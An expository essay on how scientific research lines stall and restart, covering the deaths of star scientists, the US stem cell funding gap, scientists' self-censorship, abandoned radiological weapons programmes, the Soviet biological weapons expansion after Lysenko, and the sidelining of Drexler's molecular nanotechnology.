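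After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. The collaborators had written about 11% of the papers, so total output rose by about 5%, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The non-collaborators' share kept growing, and after five years their extra papers had fully made up for the collaborators' decline. NIH grants followed the same pattern.

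The extra papers were unusually good, as measured by citations. Outsiders published about 38% more papers in the top 1% for citations, while the number in the bottom quarter hardly changed. These outsiders worked on the subfield's central topics, but the growth came from papers that cited none of its earlier literature. This suggests that capable people with different ideas had been staying away.

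Fewer than 1% of the stars sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications, and few were editors, so most were not in a position to turn outsiders away. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away mostly because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. That reluctance is a weaker barrier than a panel that can refuse funding. An established group can still deter outsiders after its leader dies. Fewer outsiders came in where the star's surviving collaborators had influence over grants or journals, and tightly connected fields were also slower to open up.

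After a leading figure died, outsiders produced 8.6% more work, and the small size of that response may be the most important finding for judging whether a stall would last. The increase is far short of reviving a dormant field, but these subfields were already busy, so they had no stall to end. In an almost empty field, the percentage could be much larger, or there might be no outsiders ready to enter. The death also removed a champion, and a line of research that depends on one could shrink, as those collaborators' work did, with nobody to replace it.

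The economists warn against applying the results to sciences with a different structure, such as particle physics, where a few huge teams do most of the work. A technology that needs one giant laboratory may have only one gatekeeper, whose departure could matter much more.

### The stem cell funding gap

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could get federal grants to study existing cell lines but not to create new lines or study those created later. This was a government policy, adopted amid a moral dispute over destroying embryos, rather than a stall with social causes, so it is useful here only as evidence of how long a funding gap lasts when people still want to do the work.

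Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the gap with citations. They counted how many later papers from the United States and from other countries cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells. American science was losing ground in many fields as other countries invested more, so they used 51 papers on RNA interference as a comparison. RNA interference is a way of switching off genes that biologists had also discovered in 1998, and the policy did not cover it.

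American output fell 35–40% short of the expected level overall, but the shortfall changed a great deal over time. These are the estimates relative to foreign output, after the comparison with RNA interference:

| Period | American output relative to foreign output |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2003, the lowest year | 60% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower on average |
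| 2007 | No statistically clear difference |

The recovery took about four years from the low point, or six from the announcement. President Obama did not lift the limits until March 2009, so the researchers had recovered without getting the federal money back. The 2007 result does not prove that the gap had closed completely, because single-year estimates are imprecise.

Private money explains part of the recovery. Furman and colleagues had no precise totals, but they think private funding roughly matched public funding in the years after the policy. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004, and by 2006 donors had given it about $50 million. Its researchers had to build duplicate laboratories to keep the work physically separate from anything that federal grants paid for. State funding came later, starting with grants from New Jersey in December 2005, when the recovery had already begun.

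The money did not reach everyone equally. Output at the top 25 American universities fell by about a third on average and recovered almost completely after 2003, while output at other institutions fell by 46% and had still not fully recovered by 2007. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001. Foreign partners often had easier access to new cell lines, so Americans could get around the limits by working with them. These partners resemble the outside funder in the restart model, except that the scientists sought them out.

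The new rules may not have been the only cause of the drop that began in 2001. After the contested election of 2000, nobody knew what the policy would be, and the NIH had put pending applications on hold. That uncertainty alone may have kept people from starting. The policy also opened the first clear route to federal money for this research, so the shortfall was relative to what scientists had hoped for. The economists' method could also miss work that cited none of the 16 early papers.

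Six years is probably close to the fastest recovery to expect, because most researchers disagreed with the limits and the journal *Science* had picked the cells as a breakthrough of the year. Work that scientists look down on would have fewer volunteers and fewer donors. The neglected genes suggest that a stall can last much longer even when nobody opposes the work. Nobody was impatient to study those genes, so nobody looked for other money when the usual grants favoured something else.

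Short gaps in funding can also do damage. Tham (2020) studied laboratories whose NIH grants were delayed at renewal. Over the two years around a delay, their spending fell by more than 20% in an average month and by more than 90% at the lowest point, mainly because they paid fewer staff. Laboratories with other grants could offset some of the loss. *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding*, a Good Science Project commentary on research into such gaps, notes that some people leave biomedicine or lose employment altogether. If a laboratory loses the only person who knows how to run an experiment, it may still be unable to run that experiment when the money returns. Harvard could hire replacements, but a laboratory in a small stalled field might not find any.

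### What scientists say they avoid

Publication data can't show why scientists never started a project, so some researchers have asked them, as Kempner, Perlis and Merz did in their interviews about "forbidden knowledge". The later paper *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024) suggests what the unwritten rules can cover. The researchers first interviewed 41 scholars, mostly to find out which conclusions their colleagues considered taboo. The most common answers were genetic or evolutionary explanations for differences between groups, especially differences in which women or Black people do worse. The researchers then chose ten taboo conclusions for a larger survey, and its answers matched the interviews well.

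These taboos concern what a study might conclude. A psychologist can measure intelligence without trouble but may hesitate to publish a particular explanation of the scores. With a taboo on building something, even starting the work may damage a person's reputation. The interviews also don't show whether the conclusions are true, because some scholars may avoid a claim that colleagues would punish them for making, while others may avoid it because they think it is wrong.

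Hostility from outside science can also slow research. *Coping with an antagonistic climate* (2025), an interview study in Sweden, describes researchers who delayed publication because they expected a backlash. One interviewee's colleague had received hundreds of phone calls over a year about a report on misinformation and groups that oppose environmental policy. But another interviewee thought scientists should be happy when people deny their findings, because denial shows the work is relevant. An attack can evidently raise a subject's standing among some of its researchers, so hostility is an unreliable way to stop research.

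In *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) studied scientists whose NIH grants political critics had called a waste of taxpayers' money. The NIH defended every grant and withdrew none. Kempner interviewed 30 of the scientists and got survey answers from 82. About half said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications, and a quarter said they had dropped entire topics. Four had moved to more secure jobs, either outside academia or with a guaranteed salary.

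Only the dropped topics contribute to a stall. A scientist who removes words to give a project a duller title still does the project, though someone counting keywords would mistake the change for a decline in research. The survey relied on scientists' own accounts and covered people who had been through a public attack, so the proportions do not apply to scientists in general. It also had no comparison group of similar scientists who had not been attacked, so it is hard to say how many would have changed topics anyway.

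The scientists had never lost their funding, so restoring it could not bring those topics back. But if a quarter of the people who might pursue a topic give it up, the rest can still start the work. In the earlier example, there was a 33% chance that at least one of 20 independent funders would start the work in the first year. If the 20 were instead scientists with their own money, and five dropped the topic, the chance would fall to 26% and the median wait would rise from a bit under two years to a bit over two. Fear of controversy could stall a topic for decades only if it affected nearly everyone able to do the work, or the few people whose approval the others need.

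## Weapons archives: radiological weapons and Soviet biology

Biomedical researchers who lose a grant can often look elsewhere for support, as American stem cell scientists did when they turned to donors and foreign partners. Weapons researchers usually don't have that option, because only a government will buy what they make and secrecy keeps outsiders from picking up work that officials have dropped. Military research might therefore stall more easily than medical research. But a government that wants a weapon can spend far more than any medical charity, whatever most scientists think of it.

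Historians have reconstructed two cases with opposite outcomes. Several countries worked on radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and gave them up, although no treaty specifically bans them. In the Soviet Union, politics had crippled genetics for decades until a few well-placed biologists persuaded the military to fund its recovery, around the time the Soviet government agreed to ban biological weapons.

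### Five programmes, no deployed weapon

The idea of a radiological weapon is as old as the atomic bomb. In May 1941 an American government committee listed radioactive material dropped from aircraft first among three possible military uses of nuclear fission, ahead of submarine engines and explosive bombs. The same month, a science fiction magazine published Robert Heinlein's "Solution Unsatisfactory", a story about radioactive dust. Samuel Meyer, Sarah Bidgood and William Potter described the coincidence in *Death Dust*, an interview with Kaplan about their 2020 article on the American and Soviet programmes. A 2023 book by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, also titled *Death Dust*, also covers Britain, Egypt and Iraq.

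The United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq all tested radiological weapons. Meyer, Bidgood and Potter (2020), of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, say that all three countries eventually decided against deploying them. Britain and Egypt stopped earlier.

The book uses structured focused comparison, a method pioneered by the political scientist Alexander George, in which the researcher asks the same questions about every case so that the answers can be compared. The questions include whether the push for the weapon came from scientists or national leaders, and when fear of a foreign weapon started to matter. Some come from Matthew Evangelista's work on the Cold War arms race. In his account, American weapons tend to start with technical experts, who build support until leaders endorse the project. Soviet officials tended to stifle such initiatives until the leadership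 reacted to something abroad, and then the whole system mobilised.

Potter and colleagues group existing theories of why states adopt or drop weapons into five families. The right-hand column of the table compares each family with what happened to radiological weapons.

| Family of explanation | What it emphasises | Radiological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| International security | Threats from rivals | Helped start the Soviet programme. Did little for the American one, because its backers did not know how much the Soviets were doing |
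| Bureaucratic politics | Bargaining among officials and organisations | American backers never won over the armed services or Congress |
| Science and technology | Scientists promoting what has become possible | Physicists proposed the weapon early, alongside the atomic bomb |
| Money and organisational capacity | Budgets, and how well an organisation can change | Plutonium production came first |
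| Status and prestige | A state's standing in the world | Probably a minor factor, since atomic bombs offered more prestige |

The book concludes that no single theory explains all five programmes, but its method would make any other conclusion hard to reach. All five ended without deployment, and comparing cases with the same outcome can identify what they had in common but can't easily show which factor was decisive. The book partly makes up for this by also following each country's chemical or nuclear weapons, several of which reached the armed forces through the same bureaucracies.

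The evidence is also much better for some countries than for others. The American chapter draws on declassified government files, while the Egyptian one depends largely on Israeli claims and the testimony of Otto Joklik, a self-proclaimed arms merchant who was probably an Israeli intelligence asset. Some international inspectors who had worked in Iraq could barely remember its radiological programme.

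### How the American and Soviet programmes ended

Backers of the American radiological weapons programme persuaded military officials with technical responsibilities to develop and test the weapon, but failed to interest the wider armed services, Congress or the executive branch. Potter and colleagues fault them for not using foreign threats to make their case. This was partly because American intelligence had missed a Soviet programme that ran for about ten years from 1947.

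The programme also had trouble getting radioactive material. Meyer, Bidgood and Potter told Kaplan that it had no production facilities of its own and that the government gave priority to plutonium for atomic bombs. In the end it lost the competition for money to the nuclear programme and the older chemical weapons programme.

Plutonium probably came first both because it had better-connected supporters and because officials judged the bomb more useful than radiological weapons. Only the first reason, institutional rivalry, is a social cause. By the early 1950s the nuclear complex was growing fast and could outbid almost anyone, but it was growing because its bombs worked. Nobody had found a military mission that clearly called for radiological weapons.

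Radiological weapons had high-level advocates in the Soviet Union. Information about American interest in them helped to start the Soviet programme, and Soviet scientists tested prototypes. By 1958 the programme's senior advocates were gone, and it faded. Potter and colleagues give several other reasons for its end: competition from chemical and nuclear weapons, bureaucratic resistance to new weapons and, to a lesser extent, concerns about health and safety. The end of the American programme also contributed by giving the Soviets less reason to continue, so the two stalls were not independent.

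It is unclear whether the champions' departure ended the Soviet programme, because they left while nuclear weapons were improving rapidly, which could also explain its end. Azoulay and colleagues could test that kind of claim in the life sciences because they had thousands of subfields to compare, but here there is only one programme. Champions may also have made less difference than the contrast between the two countries suggests, since the Americans got as far as testing without comparable champions and the Soviets never deployed the weapon despite having them.

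### Britain asks the same experts again

In Britain, the scientists who assessed radiological weapons were often the ones working on the atomic bomb. King (2022), in *A weapon too far*, traces the programme using files from the British National Archives. In 1941 a government panel complained that the scientists were concentrating too much on the bomb, and asked for more research on other ways to use radioactivity. In 1943, officials in the wartime atomic project thought a radiological weapon might be fairly humane, because people would have time to leave the contaminated area.

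William Marley, a scientist at the Harwell atomic research establishment, ended most of this optimism with a sceptical assessment in 1949 and a harsher one in 1951. John Cockcroft, Harwell's director, judged radioactive dust "about as effective as mustard gas", which was by then one of Britain's less effective chemical weapons. In 1952 American research made the War Office and the Air Ministry want to reconsider, but after consulting Marley they again accepted that the weapon was not worth the cost.

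In the restart model, two potential funders who ask the same referee behave like one, and that is roughly what happened here. A supporter of the weapon could fairly complain that it never got an independent hearing, but Marley and Cockcroft may have been right. A working party reported in October 1953 that Britain's reactors would never supply enough material to contaminate more than a very small area. To produce more, the government would have had to take money from the atomic bomb, which it had first tested the year before. In November the Chiefs of Staff agreed that Britain should put "no effort" into developing the weapon.

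American results later supported this decision. In 1955 British experts noted that the United States had spent years and millions of dollars on radiological weapons and still would not be ready to use them if war broke out. The Americans did not rely on Marley's opinion, so their experience is a partly independent check on it.

Moral doubts had some influence on Britain's decision to give up radiological weapons, but they were probably not the main reason, since the government was building atomic bombs. A Lowy Institute review of *Death Dust* gives the moral implications as one of two reasons for the decision. Marley warned that many survivors of an attack might die years later, but he called this "a serious political embarrassment". The Chiefs of Staff compared the weapon with chemical weapons on cost and scale, and worried that it would delay more important projects.

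### Iraq and the case for technical failure

If bureaucratic rivalry was the main obstacle, a country with different institutions should have done better. Iraq, which developed radiological weapons during its 1980s war with Iran, comes closest to testing this. It had no nuclear weapons, so its generals could not reject the project on the grounds that they already had something better. Its leading advocate was Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the country's military industries. According to Potter and colleagues, Iraq was also unusually welcoming to scientists who proposed new weapons.

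Iraq tested three prototypes of a radiological weapon and then abandoned the programme, even though it had a powerful champion and the country was at war. Potter and colleagues blame both technical and political obstacles, so the case does not prove that the weapon was useless. Egypt's programme in the early 1960s is weaker evidence because it was small and relied almost entirely on foreign help.

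Meyer, Bidgood and Potter combine the two kinds of explanation. In the interview, they list technical difficulties in making and maintaining the weapons, the weapons' declining usefulness compared with chemical and nuclear ones, and a lack of fear about what adversaries had. The book's account of the American programme gives more weight to its advocates' political mistakes, which it says the technical problems made worse.

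The technical and military explanation seems stronger. Competent people thought in 1941 that the weapon might work, but ten years later Britain's leading expert had dismissed it. Armed forces might have gained something from it, but they had other weapons that did the same jobs better. Iraq's later attempt had a powerful patron, and Iraq still gave up. Rivalry and weak champions probably made the American programme smaller and shorter, but it is not clear that the programme would otherwise have produced a weapon anyone wanted to keep.

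Law did not stop work on radiological weapons either. In 1948 the United Nations classed "radioactive material weapons" as weapons of mass destruction, but did not define them. Thirty years later the United States and the Soviet Union drafted a convention to ban them. It failed to win enough international support, partly because the term was still ambiguous. By then both countries had given up their own programmes, so the ban would have required little of them.

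### Poseidon

Russia has since become interested in weapons that produce as much contamination as possible. The best-known is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean to a coastal target. Potter and colleagues discuss it because official Russian slides depicted a torpedo whose payload would cause especially heavy radioactive contamination, although the usual definition of a radiological weapon excludes weapons that produce a nuclear explosion.

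Poseidon has come much closer to service than the older weapons. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that in 2014 Russia began building the submarine *Khabarovsk* to carry Poseidon, and planned to have the vessel in service by 2020. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin announced a successful test in which Poseidon's nuclear power plant ran for a time after launch. According to *The Poseidon unmanned underwater vehicle will soon go on combat duty* (Petrov, 2026), Putin told sailors on 26 July 2026 that the project was in its final stage. *Khabarovsk* first went to sea on 17 August.

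By late October, the newspaper Izvestia was describing Poseidon as a new weapon that the navy had already acquired (Gorbunov 2026, *Under the noise of battle*). That may be premature, since the submarine had begun its trials only ten weeks earlier and Russia was still building the weapon's shore facility in the Pacific.

Poseidon is only weak evidence that radiological weapons development is no longer stalled. The radiological programmes of the 1950s had to compete with nuclear weapons for money and material. Poseidon avoids that competition because it is a nuclear weapon that also spreads contamination. Russia could therefore deploy it without anyone having solved the problems that stopped Marley's contemporaries.

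### Lysenko and the lost generation

The Soviet Union started a biological weapons programme in 1928, long before it had an atomic bomb. Most of what historians know about the programme's later years comes from Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed former weapons scientists for *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Zilinskas returned to the programme's politics in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016).

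The programme lost many able microbiologists, including its founder, Yakov Fishman, to Stalin's purges in the late 1930s. The secret police arrested others and put them to work in prison laboratories. Soviet biology then suffered from the rise of Trofim Lysenko, who convinced Stalin that his agricultural methods could double or triple crop yields. Lysenko rejected Mendel's theory of inheritance, and the state stopped biologists from teaching or using it. Nikita Khrushchev continued to support Lysenko until his own fall from power in 1964. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* puts the suppression at three decades.

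Lysenkoism began as government policy, so by itself it was not a stall with social causes, but it outlasted the policy. After 1964 the state turned against Lysenko's ideas, but his followers had seniority and went on running laboratories and institutes. In the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology, let alone genetic engineering. Lysenko's followers had the same kind of power as the collaborators of deceased star scientists in Azoulay and colleagues' study, but over a whole country's biology.

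Genetics survived in places that Lysenko did not control. Some directors of physics and chemistry institutes hired geneticists under false job descriptions. The Institute of Molecular Genetics, later one of the country's leading centres, grew out of the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy. The physicists were in effect outside funders who could not revive the whole field while the ban lasted, but they kept some geneticists working in it, and those geneticists later helped found new institutes.

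Lysenko may have done less damage to the weapons programme than to Soviet biology generally. American biologists had no Lysenko, yet Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that the American weapons programme also relied on traditional methods of selecting microbes until it closed in 1969. Genetic engineering began only with American experiments in 1972 and 1973, so even good Soviet geneticists could not have given the army the technique before then. But Lysenko had deprived the Soviet Union of a generation of people who could have used it quickly once it appeared.

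### Ovchinnikov and the military card

By the late 1960s, some officials in the Soviet Ministry of Defence thought that the biological weapons programme was not "solving problems" and that the growing nuclear arsenal had made it unnecessary. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, which could have strengthened their case. Britain had already closed its own and was proposing a treaty to ban such weapons. Someone judging by the history of radiological weapons would have predicted that the Soviet programme was about to fade too.

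Instead it grew enormously, and Zilinskas attributes much of this growth to Yuri Ovchinnikov. Ovchinnikov was a gifted chemist with contacts in the West. He was also a keen member of the Communist Party, which most scientists thought was a waste of time. He became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, at about 36, and soon afterwards became one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body. He knew how far Soviet biology had fallen behind and feared the gap would keep growing.

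Ovchinnikov decided that the quickest way to get money was to propose weapons, an approach Zilinskas calls "playing the military card". In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the party's Central Committee that new biological techniques were vital to national defence. He modelled his appeal on a physicist's earlier one to Stalin for a nuclear programme. He is said to have remarked that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas admits that the quotation may be apocryphal.

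Ovchinnikov still needed a military ally, because the Politburo left most military decisions to the General Staff. He found one in General Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor who had run the biological weapons programme since 1954 and had to defend it against its critics. Ovchinnikov could offer Smirnov a scientific reason to expand the programme in return for military funding for the science.

A secret edict of 1971 gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian but reported to the military. In 1974 another edict promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. Five institutes of the Academy of Sciences, including Ovchinnikov's own, were among those that gained most from the decrees that followed. His institute now bears his name, and a later director has praised him for winning over the country's leaders, but described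 the purpose as biosecurity.

According to Leitenberg, the Central Committee approved the expansion at the very end of 1971. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention just over three months later, on 10 April 1972. The final text, which it had negotiated with the United States, left out the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspections. The convention came into force in March 1975, and the Soviet programme violated it from then on.

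### How much did the scientists matter?

This account of scientists as the driving force comes mainly from scientists themselves. The documents on the decision are still secret, and the people who worked for Biopreparat were not cleared to know what the top leadership discussed. Vladimir Pasechnik, the defector who described Ovchinnikov's memorandum, had never read it and knew its contents only from friends in the Academy. People who had spent their careers on an illegal weapons programme also had a reason to prefer a story in which the weapons were a pretext for good science.

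Zilinskas gives six reasons for the decision, and lobbying by biologists is only one of them. The old programme gave supporters a base inside the military. A large civilian biotechnology industry could provide cover. The armed forces had plenty of money and wanted any new military technology that the West had. The General Staff believed that the balance of power favoured the United States, and leaders thought they could keep the programme secret.

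Fear of American cheating may have helped as well. The KGB told scientists in secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons. For a while, the FBI and the US Army encouraged this belief by feeding false information to Soviet intelligence through a double agent, including, after November 1969, the claim that an American programme was continuing in secret. The White House and the CIA learned of this in early 1971, and the operation had stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception did not influence the decision. The Central Committee documents he has seen never mention it, but they date only from 1986 onwards, so they are limited evidence about 1971.

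Even if the scientists exaggerated their role, somebody had to tell the generals what genetic engineering could do. None of the ministries that normally built weapons worked with modern biotechnology. The old programme was also so secret that probably only a few people on the General Staff knew about it. Without Ovchinnikov or someone like him, the Soviet military would probably still have become interested in genetic engineering, since it copied so much else from the West, but it might have taken several years longer.

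### What the money bought

FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which introduces Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind. It had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. But money produced results less reliably than the programme's supporters had hoped. Leitenberg reports that in 1990, almost twenty years after the expansion began, the stockpiles still consisted of genetically unmodified strains. Scientists had created modified strains in the laboratory, but these had not replaced the older ones.

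Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that this is typical, and that developing biological weapons is slow, expensive and rarely produces what its sponsors expected, however much they invest. Her evidence includes interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, according to a review by the Arms Control Association.

According to an ISSF roundtable's summary of her account, the Soviet programme suffered from rigid central planning, shortages, political interference and secrecy. Staff learned to care more about following procedures than about whether the work succeeded, and some faked results. Secrecy also makes tacit knowledge harder to pass on. The American programme had different problems, including divided management, poor coordination, repeated reorganisations and low priority.

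These organisational problems are social obstacles that reduce what the work achieves, whereas a taboo or a lack of funding can keep people from starting it. The Soviet programme had both money and staff, so the stall would not show in its budget or staffing. Such problems are not much of a safeguard, however. The Soviet Union still produced biological agents in very large quantities, and its old strains were dangerous without any genetic engineering.

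### Why the two cases turned out differently

The argument that nuclear weapons made other weapons unnecessary helped to end work on radiological weapons in Britain and the United States. Soviet officers made the same argument against biological weapons in the late 1960s, but the programme continued. The existence of a better weapon is therefore not enough to end a programme, and the explanation for why radiological weapons were abandoned has to include their own weaknesses.

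The two cases also differ in whether scientists had other reasons to support the work. Soviet biologists needed equipment, laboratories and permission to catch up with the West, and weapons money could provide all three. Several scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in biological warfare. Radiological weapons had no similar group of frustrated scientists behind them. The physicists who understood radioactivity already had generous funding for atomic bombs and reactors, and a radiological programme would have competed with those projects. A dangerous line of research may therefore be easier to restart when it can fund something that respectable scientists want anyway.

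The Soviet case also shows how much research can depend on a single patron. Zilinskas quotes the historian Nikolai Krementsov on the "total dependence of science on its sole patron", the party and the state. While they favoured Lysenko, hardly anyone could work openly on genetics. After they changed their minds, a few well-connected people were enough to start a huge programme. An American biologist with an unpopular idea could have approached more funders, but probably could not have persuaded any of them to build dozens of secret facilities.

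The effect of military money on the restart is hard to separate from the effect of new technology. The funding arrived in 1971, and the decisive American experiments followed over the next two years. Soviet genetics would probably have recovered somewhat in the 1970s even without the army, because the ban had ended and the new techniques had been published. The army's money mainly affected how fast the field recovered and what the biologists worked on.

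Once the Soviet biological programme had grown, it no longer depended on its senior advocates. It survived Smirnov's retirement in 1985 and Ovchinnikov's death in 1988, whereas the radiological programme had faded when its advocates left. American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev's government to close the biological programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, according to Leitenberg, without success. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge, but they kept their jobs. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that nobody outside Russia knew when, or whether, the programme had ended, and that three of the military laboratories were still closed to foreign inspectors.

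## Molecular nanotechnology: a field shut out of its own funding programme

Yuri Ovchinnikov got money for ordinary biology by promising weapons, but in American nanotechnology, talk of danger made funding harder to get. From 2000 a US government programme put large sums into research on very small structures. Some of the scientists who benefited feared that stories about runaway machines would turn the public against the research, so they told the public that the machines were impossible. The programme largely excluded Eric Drexler, who had proposed the machines and made the word "nanotechnology" famous.

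### Drexler's assemblers

Drexler came to the subject from futurism. According to Mody's *Small, but Determined* (2004), as a student at MIT in the late 1970s he was a protégé of Gerard O'Neill, who promoted space travel, and of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described "assemblers", programmable molecule-sized machines that would build things by positioning reactive molecules precisely. Edge's *Molecular Manufacturing* lists an SUV, a sailboat and a spacecraft among the things a fleet of assemblers was supposed to build without human help. According to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, he expected assemblers within 30 years.

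An assembler could also build more assemblers. The most famous fear was that these self-copying machines would consume the whole biosphere, a worst case Drexler called "grey goo". He also worried about deliberate abuse. But he did not want anyone to hold back, because he thought the technology was inevitable and that failing to develop it in a competitive world would amount to unilateral disarmament.

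His technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), grew out of his MIT doctorate and describes something closer to a factory, where nothing roams loose. Conveyors carry molecular parts to positioning devices, which join small parts into larger ones until the product is big enough to see. Drexler expected these factories to be extremely productive, because a moving part a million times smaller can work a million times as fast, so output per kilogram of machinery rises by the same factor. Even *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a sceptical forum post, calls the thesis behind the book "an impressive first theoretical pass".

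### How mechanosynthesis works

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift through a liquid and collide at random. A chemist controls the result by choosing molecules that will react in some places and not in others. In mechanosynthesis, a machine holds a reactive molecule and pushes it against one chosen spot. This prevents many unwanted reactions by keeping the molecule away from anything else it could react with.

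Drexler gave an example in 2003. A machine holds a tool with reactive carbon attached to its tip by a double bond. The machine moves the tip towards a strained pair of carbon atoms on the workpiece, and the reactive carbon bonds to them without extra energy. To release the carbon from the tool, the machine twists the tool by 90 degrees, which breaks one half of the double bond, and then pulls, which breaks the other half and leaves the carbon on the workpiece.

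Drexler calculated that, with well-chosen molecules, a machine could do this about a million times a second, as reliably as a computer switches its transistors, but in 2003 no one had yet demonstrated it.

### Public money and public fear

Drexler had some early political success. Al Gore, then a senator, heard him testify in 1992 and said he could not remember a more interesting panel, according to Creative Loafing. In 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal programme for research at the scale of atoms and molecules.

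Most of the research the programme paid for had little to do with assemblers. The physicist Richard Jones worked in the field and advised a national funding agency. In *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (Jones, 2011), he describes nanotechnology as a collection of older fields, such as colloid chemistry, materials science and semiconductor physics. When governments attached money to the new name, these fields had a clear incentive to adopt it. Adopting it also meant that a scare about assemblers could cost them their funding.

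Public fear of nanotechnology spread in 2000, the same year the funding arrived. That April Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy made grey goo widely known and urged people to give up research that was too dangerous. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of escaped nanomachines, followed in 2002.

It worried Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. Smalley had read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and said it had led him into nanotechnology. He then became a leading campaigner for a national research programme. In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers could not work. According to *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), he also believed that speculation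 about the dangers threatened public support for the field. Drexler quoted him as saying that nobody should let "this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" scare them away from nanotechnology.

Jones, too, thinks that fears of grey goo gave mainstream scientists a strong reason to argue in public that Drexler's vision was impossible. Fear of harm therefore mattered indirectly. This was not deliberate restraint, because the scientists who opposed assemblers did not think anyone could build them, and Drexler, who thought they were dangerous, wanted to go ahead. Smalley's interest in his conclusion does not make it wrong, so his arguments still need an answer.

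### What Smalley and Drexler argued

*Chemical & Engineering News* published four letters between Drexler and Smalley on 1 December 2003. The letters started from two objections Smalley had made in 2001. The first was that an assembler would need a separate "finger" to control each atom near the reaction, and the fingers would be too fat to fit. The second was that the fingers would be sticky, so an atom would bond to the finger holding it and would not come off in the right place.

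Drexler replied that none of his designs had fingers. In them, the machine positions a whole reactive molecule, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. He pointed out that enzymes have no fingers either, and neither do ribosomes, which cells use to build proteins.

Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he objected that enzymes need water and that living things cannot make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials modern technology depends on. If Drexler meant an enzyme-like tool that worked without water, Smalley asked what this new chemistry was, since it had "eluded us for centuries".

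Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Chemical groups fixed next to the reactive one could do the jobs that water and catalysts normally do. Chemists already knew how to make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes, and he proposed to add control over where the molecules reacted. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could change the molecules or the angle at which they met, or choose something else to build.

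Smalley made his best argument in his last letter. When two molecules react, many atoms move at once, and the reaction has to follow a particular path through a space with many dimensions. A robot arm controls only a few of those dimensions. If it pushes two molecules together, they will react, but usually in the wrong way. Smalley had never seen a convincing argument that the reliable reactions and products would amount to more than "a very, very short list".

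Only experiments could show how many reactions were on the list. The number matters because a factory that can do only three reactions cannot build much, and certainly not a copy of itself. Neither man could point to a mechanosynthesis experiment that would settle the question. Smalley overreached when he took Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a sign that Drexler secretly agreed with him. Drexler said that the analysis in *Nanosystems* had survived a decade of scientific scrutiny, but Jones thinks that most people had not examined its details.

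Smalley ended the exchange by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had been reading essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible.

### The study that Congress left out

Meanwhile, Congress was writing the nanotechnology programme into law. The House passed its bill on 7 May 2003 by 405 votes to 19, according to NIH's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003) reports that the bill authorised $2.4 billion over three years, and that most of the floor debate concerned possible effects on society. The bill's text, published by the U.S. Congress, defined nanotechnology broadly enough to include assemblers. Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, had also made the case to the House Science Committee for molecular manufacturing,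 as Drexler's supporters now called his proposal. She and Drexler had founded the institute to prepare society for the technology.

Drexler wanted an independent review of whether molecular manufacturing could work. The final Act, which President Bush signed in December 2003, left this out and ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly" instead. Nanotechnology Now's *Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) protested the change and asked readers to write to their representatives. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves without a machine to position them. According to Jones, scientists understood this well in theory, and companies already used it on a large scale, including in stain-resistant trousers. A study of its feasibility would reveal little about assemblers.

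The journalist Ed Regis wrote in 2004 that Drexler's critics had landed "what may be a decisive one-two punch", beginning with the published letters. The Act did not forbid work on mechanosynthesis, but it gave federal agencies no reason to pay for it. *Assessing the Nanotech Revolution*, published in The New Atlantis in spring 2005, noted that members of both parties had praised the programme in Drexler's language of building things atom by atom. Yet nearly all federal spending on nanotechnology, which was about to exceed $1 billion a year, went to more ordinary research.

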